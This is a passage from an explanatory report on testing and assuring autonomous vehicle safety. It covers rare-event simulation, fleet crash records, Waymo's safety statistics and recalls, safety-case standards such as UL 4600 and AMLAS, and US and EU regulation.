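Importance sampling does something similar in simulation, but produces an estimate for traffic as a whole. The simulator draws each encounter x from a distribution g that contains far more dangerous encounters than real traffic, whose distribution is f. It then corrects for this by giving each crash the weight f(x)/g(x). After N runs, the estimated crash probability is

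(1/N) × the sum of f(x)/g(x) over the runs that ended in a crash.

If g makes a kind of encounter 1,000 times more common than it really is, each such encounter is given a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimate is right on average. This requires g to include every kind of encounter that can cause a crash.

For example, suppose another car cuts in dangerously close in 1 of every 100,000 encounters, and the delivery vehicle hits that car one time in ten. The crash probability is then 1 in a million. Measuring it to within 20 percent by simulating ordinary traffic would take about 96 million encounters. If half the simulated encounters are close cut-ins instead, each crash is weighted by 0.00001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.00002. In 10,000 runs, about 500 would end in a crash, giving an estimate of 500 × 0.00002 ÷ 10,000, or 1 in a million. About 1,800 runs would be enough for the same 20 percent margin, less than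 1/50,000 of the number needed with ordinary traffic.

The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the engineers have overlooked a danger. Suppose the vehicle also crashes in 1 of every 500,000 ordinary encounters, for a reason nobody suspects. The true crash probability is then 3 in a million. The 5,000 ordinary encounters in the simulation have only a 1 percent chance of including such a crash, so the company will almost certainly report 1 in a million, with a narrow margin of error. If such a crash does occur, its weight is about 2, and the estimate jumps to 201 in a million.

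### Traffic that learns to cause crashes

Choosing g by hand is manageable for one cut-in but not for ten cars interacting over several minutes. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation* (2018) had software adjust g as it learned which conditions led to crashes. On a simulated highway, this method was 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary random sampling.

Shuo Feng and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported much larger gains in *Nature* in 2023. In their simulation, the surrounding cars behave like those in recorded traffic most of the time. At critical moments, a neural network decides how likely a nearby car is to make a dangerous move, and the results are weighted to correct for the extra danger. Because these moments are so rare that a network trained on all the data would learn very little from them, the researchers removed the uneventful moments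 from the training data and joined the critical ones together.

Researchers tested a real automated car among simulated cars on highway and urban test tracks, and estimated that this was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic. Because the other cars existed only in software, the test could not show whether the vehicle's cameras and lidar would detect real ones.

Some newer work is about what such tests can show. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) models the probability of failure per scenario and finds that neither scenario tests nor road miles are always better. Road data can also mislead if they differ from the driving the claim covers, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) examines how data fidelity affects an assessment.

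### How simulator error limits the savings

A simulated scenario test is reliable only to the extent that the simulator models sensors, brakes and people accurately. In the camera attacks on robot arms, models that coped well with simulated projection mostly failed on the real arm. A vehicle could likewise pass 300 simulated trials and still perform badly with a real pedestrian.

Importance sampling also depends on the traffic frequencies in f. If close cut-ins are three times as common in the delivery company's city as in the data behind the simulator, the true crash probability is three times the estimate. Running more simulations would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

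When a network controls the simulated traffic and searches for crashes, it will also find the simulator's mistakes. If simulated cars can change lanes faster than real tyres allow, the network may learn to cause crashes that could never happen on a real road. Engineers can spot these by watching the replays, but the replays won't show them real crashes that the simulator is unable to produce.

The company can check the simulator against track tests, but this gives up some of the savings. Suppose the simulator predicts a collision in 10 percent of close cut-ins, but the real vehicle hits a soft target in 10 of 50 track runs. The true figure is then probably between 11 and 33 percent, which puts the crash probability between 1.1 and 3.3 in a million. More simulations would not narrow this range, because its width depends on the 50 track runs.

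### Why an attacker escapes the statistics

All these methods estimate how often a vehicle fails when situations arise in some regular proportion, but an attacker chooses the situation. In the importance sampling formula, this replaces f with a distribution that puts all its weight on one input that makes the vehicle fail. If such an input exists and the attacker can find and produce it, the failure probability is close to 1, even if the input would never occur by chance.

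Suppose a certain pattern of shapes on a poster makes the delivery vehicles brake hard, and they would encounter it by accident once in 10 billion miles. The fleet could drive 275 million miles with a 97 percent chance of never seeing it. But an attacker who works out the pattern could print it and put it up on ten streets the same day.

Adversarial traffic simulation doesn't fix this, despite its name. Its cars make dangerous moves, but it weights the results by how often those moves occur in ordinary driving. This weighting is correct for estimating accidents but meaningless for attacks, which have no ordinary frequency.

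### What to report about attackers instead

The company can report which known classes of attack it has tested, such as altered signs, lidar jamming, satellite drift and stolen keys, and what happened in each case. If it has tested 18 of 20 classes, its coverage is 90 percent. The vehicle could still withstand fewer than 90 percent of attacks, because attackers will prefer the two untested classes or a new one. Coverage within a class can also go out of date. Error correction stopped the earlier Rowhammer attacks on graphics cards, but a stronger one later got past it.

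Another useful figure is the expert effort spent without success. Three specialists with full access to the vehicle for eight weeks put in 960 hours. This suggests that an attacker with similar skills and access would probably need more than a few weeks, and the company can compare that effort with what an attack would be worth to the attacker. The zero-failure bound, which would give at most one success per 320 hours, does not apply here because each hour is a different attempt and an outsider may know a method that the team does not.

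The company can also test the specialists by secretly planting ten weaknesses. If they find nine, their failure to find others is fairly reassuring, but if they find only four, it means very little. Even finding nine is less reassuring about weaknesses unlike the planted ones.

Of these measures, only certified limits cover attacks nobody has thought of, as long as the attacks stay within the stated conditions. With the defence that classifies an image in 100 strips, the company can prove for a given image that no patch of a certain size will change the answer. If 700 of 1,000 test images of stop signs have this guarantee, the certified share is 70 percent, with a sampling margin of about 3 points. But an attacker can choose a sign and a time of day that produce images without the guarantee.

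Physical limits on a vehicle do not depend on its camera images. If a separate controller holds the vehicle to 15 miles an hour, the vehicle has a quarter of the kinetic energy it would have at 30, whatever an attacker shows to its cameras. The company would then have to protect the speed controller, but a speed controller needs much less testing than a perception model.

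## Tracking failures after deployment

Some failures will first appear on the road, however much a company tests its vehicles before launch. To find these failures and check the repairs, the company needs records that connect each failure with how much the fleet drove, where it drove, and which software it was running.

### What a fleet should record

A failure rate is the number of events divided by the exposure, the amount of driving in which they could have happened. Miles are a reasonable measure of exposure for crashes, but not for every failure. If delivery vehicles sometimes pass stopped school buses, the company should divide the violations by the number of stopped buses its vehicles met. A rate per mile would fall every summer because fewer school buses run, even if the software stayed the same.

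A small fleet has too few crashes to learn much from them alone. At the rate Waymo reports for its robotaxis, the 100 delivery vehicles would have two or three injury crashes a year. The company should therefore also record near misses, such as a pedestrian passing within a metre of a moving vehicle, and interventions, such as remote advice or a manual retrieval. These are more frequent, but their counts are easier to distort. For example, Waymo's vehicles have needed less remote help at dark traffic lights since the San Francisco blackout because Waymo changed their instructions, which does not show that they cross more safely.

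Each incident record should include the software and map versions, the weather, and the sensor data from the preceding seconds. The company should also save a random sample of uneventful driving. If eight of ten near misses happened in rain, engineers need to know how much of the driving was in rain to tell whether near misses are more likely in rain.

### Crash reports under the Standing General Order

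Since 2021, NHTSA has required certain companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). They apply only to companies that the agency has named and served with the order, of which there are 106 according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The delivery company would not have to report crashes until NHTSA added it to the list.

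A listed company must report a crash on a public road if the driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. For driverless vehicles, the deadline depends on the outcome:

| Deadline | Crashes covered |
|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | Somebody dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle needs towing |
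| The 15th of the next month | Other crashes with more than $1,000 of damage, or with less if the driverless vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

An unverified claim in a news report is enough to start the deadline for reporting a crash to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). When a Waymo vehicle struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the formal report on 28 January. Late or false reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

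NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold three fields: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was within its operating conditions, and the written narrative. Outsiders need the version to compare crashes before and after an update, and without the narrative they may not be able to tell what the vehicle did wrong, if anything.

The reports also don't include mileage, which the order doesn't require, so they are nearly useless for measuring safety. Sixteen crashes would be alarming for a smaller robotaxi developer such as Avride, which is on NHTSA's list, if they happened over 200,000 miles, but might be a good total over 20 million. In 2026, commenters proposed changes to the order, and NHTSA declined to add mileage or near misses. It describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies, and says it can request mileage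 during an investigation, which is reasonable for an agency looking for defects.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance, whoever was at fault. Its percentages imply roughly these counts:

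| Outcome | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

The range in the first row reflects the uncertainty that comes from counting so few crashes. Waymo would have a 2.5 percent chance of three or fewer serious crashes over this distance if its true average were 8.8, and the same chance of three or more if its true average were 0.62. Dividing these averages by the human figure of 58 gives a range of 1 to 15 percent.

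The city figures agree with this count, since they imply one serious crash in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none elsewhere. Waymo lists a 100 percent reduction in Atlanta, but that percentage means little because human drivers would be expected to have only about two serious crashes over the distance Waymo drove there, and would have none about 15 percent of the time.

To build the benchmark, Waymo's researchers used police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. They gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary within a city. They counted vehicles involved in crashes, rather than crashes, for both Waymo and human drivers. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles per mile with human drivers' crashes per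 mile would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad as it is.

Waymo also raises the injury crash figure for human drivers, on the assumption that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo doesn't correct the other two rows for unreported crashes, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat better than they are.

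Some problems with the comparison may favour Waymo. The company counts a serious injury only if a police report confirms it, and lists the case as unknown if it can't get the report. Five more confirmed cases would cut the reduction in serious injuries to 86 percent. The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, and Waymo's vehicles drive some of their miles empty, when no occupant can be injured. But even at the upper end of the statistical uncertainty, the serious-injury benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for Waymo to be no safer than human drivers. These problems seem unlikely to add up to an error that large.

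Peer reviewers have checked the method but not the latest numbers. Waymo's journal papers describe the benchmark and compare crashes over 7.1 million miles and later 56.7 million, the latter about a fifth of the current distance. The company publishes its mileage and the identification numbers of the crashes it counts, so other researchers can repeat the calculation. It does not report deaths separately because it considers the mileage too low for a meaningful comparison.

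### Outside checks and what remains in dispute

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, separately analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, very close to Waymo's own figure. For all crashes that a person would typically report to the police, the reduction was 68 percent.

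The second figure depends on which crashes researchers judged serious enough to count. Until 2025, companies had to report even a vehicle scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. After removing duplicates and events that weren't real crashes, IIHS researchers read the remaining 736 reports from several companies and decided that only 22 percent described crashes an ordinary driver would be expected to report. Waymo's driverless vehicles had 64 of these crashes, compared with about 200 expected. If the researchers had counted twice as many Waymo crashes, the reduction would have been 36 percent.

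Results also varied between cities. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes for San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures could both be correct if the vehicles avoid dangerous crashes there much better than minor ones.

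IIHS used companies' own crash reports and Waymo's own mileage, so its study checks the analysis more than the data. Insurance claims are a separate source. Waymo describes a study by the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, that found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo than for all drivers and 90 percent fewer than for drivers of recent cars. The second comparison makes it unlikely that older cars in the human group explain the difference, although Swiss Re carried out the study in collaboration with Waymo.

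The remaining dispute is mostly about what the comparison shows. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a careful driver. Waymo acknowledges that it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. IIHS president David Harkey accepts that the vehicles are safer "on a limited scale", but says current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. A fleet can also have a low crash rate and still repeat specific failures.

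### Failures that the average hides

Waymo's vehicles began passing stopped school buses after a software update. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its vehicles were already programmed to get out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how they predict the behavior of other road users. The software could now treat a vehicle that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on to clear the way.

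Waymo's monitoring detected an early case on 22 September, and the company's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Waymo knows of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and of no collisions. Under NHTSA's order, a violation without a collision doesn't count as a crash, even if children are close by. NHTSA opened its investigation because of a media report. In Austin, the NTSB could examine the January case on video because the school bus had cameras that record passing vehicles.

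Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November. It believed its vehicles were now better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), but more reports followed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) puts the Austin school district's count at about two dozen by January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes another case on 25 March. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* concludes that the recall failed to fully address the problem. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into the recall because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was supposedly complete.

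The second failure involved a single vehicle. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-an-hour road, detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The Washington Times (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the vehicle away. The error was in the vehicle's response, since its perception had worked well enough.

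Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles running the fifth or sixth generation of its driving system. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo restricted their operation the same day with weather limits and map changes while it developed a permanent remedy. Waymo's safety comparison covers five areas but not San Antonio, so the published rates include neither the San Antonio vehicle's miles nor its loss.

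The comparison also excludes freeways. In July 2026, Waymo filed another recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), because its vehicles could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. These recalls are consistent with the finding that Waymo has fewer injury crashes on city streets, because that finding doesn't cover failures that injured nobody or happened elsewhere.

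### Comparing before and after a fix

NHTSA's query shows that the school bus update did not end the violations, but not whether it reduced them. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Suppose there were 20 incidents before the fix and 30 after it, but the vehicles encountered four times as many stopped buses in the later period. Most of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the rate per stopped bus had fallen by more than 60 percent.

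The exact dates of violations also matter. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five violations followed a letter from Waymo dated 5 November. Installation of the new software only began that day, so some of those vehicles may still have had the old version. The cause of each violation matters too. The one in January followed a remote agent's wrong answer, and a change to the vehicle's own priorities would not prevent another like it. A useful comparison needs the software version, the cause and the number of buses met for every incident.

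Small numbers can also make a fix look better than it is. Say the delivery vehicles commit eight violations at 2,000 stopped buses before an update and two at the next 2,000. That is a 75 percent drop. But if the update did nothing, each of the ten violations would be equally likely to fall in either period, and the chance that two or fewer fall in the second is

(1 + 10 + 45)/1,024 = 5.5 percent.

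The company would need more data before concluding that the update worked. It should also consider that it wrote the update after an unusually bad spell, which tends to be followed by a better one anyway. To account for this, it could install the update on half the fleet first and compare both halves on the same streets in the same weeks. It shouldn't delay a safety fix for long to do this, but an update usually takes some days to reach every vehicle, and the company can compare the two groups during those days without further delay.

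An operating restriction is harder to check. If Waymo keeps its vehicles away from roads that might flood, a year without another loss may only mean that they encountered no floods. In May, NHTSA noted that the permanent remedy was still under development and told Waymo to describe it. Engadget reported that Waymo's vehicles stopped and got stuck when they encountered flooded streets in San Francisco that November, which is still a failure but a safer one than driving into the water.

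### Reliability-growth plots

To follow a problem over many updates, engineers can plot the total number of failures against the total distance driven. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points often lie close to a straight line, which corresponds to

N(t) = a tᵇ,

where N is the number of failures after t miles. If b is 1, the failure rate is constant. If b is below 1, failures are becoming rarer. The current rate is the slope of the curve, bN/t.

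Suppose the delivery vehicles make needless emergency stops as follows:

| Total miles | Total stops | Average rate so far, per million miles | Current rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20 | 200 | 100 |
| 400,000 | 40 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,600,000 | 80 | 50 | 25 |

The number of stops doubles each time the distance quadruples, so b is 0.5 and the current rate is half the average so far. If the trend continues, the next 200,000 miles should bring about five stops. Suppose the company installs an update and counts 12 over that distance instead. A count that high would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time, so the engineers should suspect the update.

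Like other reliability growth models, the plot is of little use for very rare failures. It can also hide a new problem if the company combines every kind of failure on one line. Twenty fewer needless stops would hide five new school bus violations, even though the violations matter more, so each serious type of failure needs its own plot.

### Regression tests and new software

A regression test repeats an old situation on new software to check that the vehicle still handles it correctly. After every failure, the company should add the situation to its tests, with variations in speed, position and light. Replaying the recording isn't always enough, because if the new software brakes earlier than the old software did, a cyclist in the recording won't react. The test then needs a simulator in which other road users can respond.

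The school bus fault shows what to test. Waymo changed how its vehicles predict movement, but the harm came from an older rule about giving way, so a test of prediction accuracy alone could have shown an improvement. A test that required the whole vehicle to stay still until the bus retracted its stop arm, even with traffic held up, would have been much more likely to catch the fault. The delivery company could add a case in which remote staff give the wrong answer, and one in which a broken-down bus never retracts its arm, to check that the fix doesn't leave vehicles waiting forever.

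Regression tests matter because miles driven before an update are weaker evidence about the system after it. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA gave for Waymo in October 2025, the faulty release would have covered about 18 million miles in nine weeks. Human drivers would have had about four serious-injury crashes over that distance. Even if the release had none, the zero-failure bound would only rule out rates above about 80 percent of the human rate, which is much weaker than the 95 percent reduction for all versions together.

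Waymo pools data from all its software versions because splitting it by version would leave too little for each. This is a fair way to measure the effect of its service so far. The company relies on a separate approval process for new releases.

### Records for other kinds of robots

NHTSA's order covers motor vehicles on public roads, so it excludes warehouse and surgical robots. It probably also excludes delivery robots built for pavements, because the agency defines a motor vehicle as one made primarily for public roads.

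Surgical robots have the next best failure records in the United States. Manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused, and the Food and Drug Administration publishes the reports. The reports don't include the number of operations, so they can't be used alone to calculate a rate. Warehouse employers must report deaths, amputations and hospital admissions to the workplace safety agency OSHA, but not how many hours their robots ran. There appears to be no national reporting requirement for pavement delivery robots.

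Private registers fill some of the gaps. The Machine Record collects incidents involving all kinds of commercial robots and links to its sources. Its entry on the school bus query, *NHTSA opened a recall query*, gives the number of vehicles as 2,895 but relies on three press reports and doesn't link to the document NHTSA had published. Such a register is useful for finding incidents but not for estimating how common they are, because journalists don't report every minor collision.

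Operators could calculate injury rates from simple records. If a warehouse runs 200 robots for 4,000 hours a year each and they injure three people, the rate is 3.75 injuries per million robot-hours, with a range of about 0.8 to 11. Ten warehouses that counted injuries and hours the same way could narrow that range considerably within a year by pooling their records.

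## Assembling and judging the safety case

Before the delivery company lets its vehicles cross junctions, somebody has to judge whether the evidence from hazard analyses, track tests and crash records is good enough, and other people should be able to check that judgement. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

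A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the vehicle gives way to cross traffic". Evidence is a result that somebody can inspect, such as 300 track runs without a collision. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and it is often the weakest part. A company using the 300 runs as evidence would have to argue that the track resembles its streets, that the runs included hard cases, and that the vehicle ran the software the company plans to release.

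*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of automated-driving tests at several companies, suggests checking such points at "evidence gates" before a system moves to the next stage. The checks cover scenario quality, whether the simulator suits the purpose, and whether the tested system matches the one going on the road. The gates combine criteria that different participants reported separately, so they are a proposal and may not match any one company's practice.

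### A safety case for crossing junctions

Suppose the delivery vehicles cross five junctions per mile, which comes to about 18 million crossings a year for the whole fleet. The top claim is that the vehicles are acceptably safe at junctions in this city, within their operating conditions. The company defines "acceptably safe" as at most one injury crash a year at junctions, and adds a separate condition for attacks because attacks have no stable rate.

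| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs | Doubt left open |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents: with every part working, the fleet has at most 0.9 injury crashes a year at junctions | Hazard analysis, staged conflicts, weighted simulation, supervised driving | Situations nobody listed, wrong traffic frequencies in the simulator |
| Hardware faults: they add at most 0.1 a year | Fault injection, tests of backup brakes and steering, nightly computer checks | A shared cause that disables a part and its backup, a defective computer that passes in the depot |
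| Attacks: no tested attack makes a vehicle enter a junction unsafely, and one stolen computer does not give access to the others | Altered signs, jammed sensors, attempts by specialists with full access, a separate key for each vehicle | Untested attacks, methods published after the tests |

A few hundred staged trials may not be enough to support the first sub-claim. Suppose another driver runs a red light into a delivery vehicle's path once in 200,000 crossings, or about 91 times a year. After 300 trials without a collision, the zero-failure bound is 1 percent, which still allows 0.9 collisions a year. If each collision could injure somebody, this situation would use up the whole allowance for accidents. After 3,000 trials without a collision, it would use a tenth of it.

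The case also needs an argument that the three sub-claims cover everything. In a blackout like San Francisco's, vehicles in working order, with no attacker around, could still block an ambulance while waiting for remote staff. The company would have to add a sub-claim about blocked traffic, because its definition of acceptable safety counts only crashes.

Doubts about the sub-claims also add up. If a reviewer is 95 percent confident in each of the three sub-claims and the doubts are independent, the reviewer should be only about 86 percent confident that all three are true.

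### UL 4600

UL 4600 is a US standard for the safety cases of products that operate without human supervision. Its current scope includes driverless lorries (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). The standard sets out the topics that a safety case must address but leaves the engineering to the company. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), included long lists of prompts to remind teams of things they might have forgotten, such as construction vehicles.

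This approach suits new technology because nobody yet knows the right pass mark for every kind of driving system. But outsiders learn less from conformance, since two companies can both conform with very different levels of risk.

The standard calls for an independent assessment, but Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that the assessor may be an employee of the company. Koopman encourages companies to use an outside firm. A company receives no special certificate and might never announce that it conforms. Koopman said that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". The standard's second edition gave the assessor a more substantive role.

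### AMLAS for machine-learned parts

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, covers the part of the safety case that deals with the machine-learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces documents and part of the argument.

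The method's main strength is that it connects a hazard to something engineers can measure. In one of its examples, a car 50 metres from a crossing must correctly identify the pedestrians on or near the crossing and their positions. This leads to narrower requirements for the model, which must place each person within 5 pixels and detect whether anyone is present with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever the person's pose and across a defined range of lighting. These requirements in turn determine what data is needed, such as images from every time of day. The company then verifies the model on data the developers didn't use and must show that the verification was independent of development.

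The accuracy of 0.93 is an illustration, and it is far from a miss rate of 1 pedestrian in 1,000. Hawkins and colleagues suggest compensating for errors in single images by taking a majority vote over several. If a model is right in 80 percent of images and its errors are independent, a majority of five is right 94 percent of the time. But a model that misses a person in a dark coat will probably miss them in the next four images too. A safety case that relies on a majority vote therefore needs evidence about how errors in consecutive images are related.

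AMLAS assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct, which must be shown in the safety case for the whole vehicle. It mainly addresses models trained on labelled examples before release. It also requires a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to a pedestrian emergency-braking component, counts 34 items of safety evidence.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

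Waymo described its general approach to safety cases in Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, and published the criteria it uses to approve a release two years later. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company applies them before safety-relevant software updates, moves into new areas and changes of vehicle. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve, which fall roughly into three groups:

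| Group | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Engineering | Hazard analysis, cybersecurity, verification of requirements |
| Predicted driving | Avoiding collisions that others start, collision rates, blocking traffic, obeying traffic rules, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, severe crashes |
| Known and new problems | Worst plausible outcome of each bug, tracking of unresolved risks, monitoring in service |

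In its collision avoidance test, Waymo can compare its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is always watching the road. This partly addresses the complaint that average human drivers are too easy to beat. But the comparison covers only staged conflicts that other road users start, so it can't replace a crash rate for attentive drivers.

Experts responsible for each method report to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to a safety board. The board can approve a release with conditions, such as a cap on mileage, fewer cities or a gradual rollout. No criterion automatically outranks the others. Favarò and colleagues say that a single failing indicator seldom determines the decision, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments in the past.

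Outsiders can read the criteria and check Waymo's crash results against its published mileage, but they can't check the targets, which the paper leaves out, or the score of any particular release. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators must agree on what to measure before they set common minimums. That is a reasonable argument for delaying an industry standard, but a weaker reason for a company not to publish the targets it already uses.

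The school bus fault shows why this matters. Waymo's list includes obeying traffic rules, yet the August 2025 release made its vehicles drive past stopped buses. Perhaps the tests had no suitable bus scenario, or the release scored badly there and the board accepted it on other grounds. An outsider can't tell which, and each explanation would call for a different remedy.

### When a security assumption fails

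Most evidence about accidents rests on the assumption that nobody has interfered with the sensors. The delivery vehicles' lidar also misses 5 percent of the pedestrians that the camera misses, so the two sensors together fail to detect about 1 pedestrian in 20,000. If somebody jams the lidar, the vehicles depend on the camera alone, which misses about 1 in 1,000. The original tests were correct, but the claim based on them now understates the miss rate by a factor of about 20.

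The safety case should therefore state each such assumption next to the claims that depend on it and give a way to detect when it stops being true. AMLAS requires such monitoring for key assumptions about the system and its surroundings, and it includes hostile inputs among the errors the system must handle. For example, if a vehicle detects jamming, it can slow down and stop relying on the two-sensor figure.

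Other assumptions fail outside the vehicle. Suppose the company's safety case relies on error-correcting memory to protect its perception model on rented graphics cards. The company should have reopened that claim the day GPUThor was published in August 2026, even if it had seen no attack. Staff could then have found every claim that cited error correction, moved the model to cards that run only trusted code, and checked the model file again before signing the next update.

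Waymo's cybersecurity criterion weighs how difficult an attack would be against how much harm it could do, and considers the chance of an attempt only where information is available. This seems sensible because past attack rates are a poor guide to future ones. But Favarò and colleagues assign cybersecurity only to the system's architecture, not to its behaviour on the road, so it is unclear which criterion would cover a printed poster that makes a vehicle brake when no one has tampered with the vehicle itself.

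### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups and fail-safe plans. They must also resist attempts to alter their behaviour, including through poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The Article sets no numerical thresholds, so a provider still has to argue that its system's level is appropriate.

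The EU has delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as safety components in road traffic management, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product-safety law already covers. Article 15 does not apply directly to ordinary road vehicles, which fall under the rules on type approval, the official approval that a vehicle model needs before sale. The Act requires the European Commission to take requirements like Article 15's into account when it writes new type-approval rules.

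The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers machines such as warehouse robots. Their control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. An outside body must also assess some safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

For road vehicles, UN Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to have a certified system for managing cybersecurity, from development until after production ends. The manufacturer must also monitor attacks, report to the approval authority at least once a year, and show that it has assessed and tested each vehicle type. The regulation binds manufacturers in the EU and other places that apply it, but not in the United States.

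Rules for the driving itself are less settled. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a much narrower task than running a driverless city service. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that this regulation and the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. It also finds them unclear about which harms count beyond accident statistics. A broader UN regulation on automated driving, which relies on a safety case, was due for a vote in June 2026. New UN regulations normally enter into force at least six months after adoption, so it could not take effect before about the start of 2027.

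### Self-certification and the Cybercab

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) explains that NHTSA sets the standards and can investigate afterwards. According to Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala*, a manufacturer may not issue a certificate if reasonable care would give it reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading. If a vehicle is defective or violates a standard, the usual remedy is a recall.

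On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an audit query the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will examine the data behind Tesla's certificate, including how much Tesla relied on treating some standards as inapplicable. Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit* notes that an audit query is not an allegation of misconduct.

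A week later, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests to answer under oath. One concerns a standard that requires a foot control for the brakes, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla certified the car with temporary controls and then removed them.

Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* that Tesla could be fined up to $139 million for failing to answer the order properly. This penalty does not apply to the car's design. The daily rate is the same as for late crash reports, and at that rate a single violation would take almost 14 years to reach the maximum.

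Tesla answered by the 30 October deadline and asked NHTSA to keep the whole response confidential. UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response* reports that the only substantial public document is a 30-page guide for emergency services. NHTSA's chief counsel can require a public version. The agency has not said that the Cybercab breaks any standard.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, applied for an exemption for its car without a steering wheel. The exemption limits Zoox to 2,500 vehicles a year, and Zoox had to withdraw its claims of full compliance.

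Even a complete public answer from Tesla would leave open whether the software drives safely. The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, but not how well software drives, so the delivery company could meet all of them with a vehicle that runs red lights.

### Confirmation bias and the replies to it

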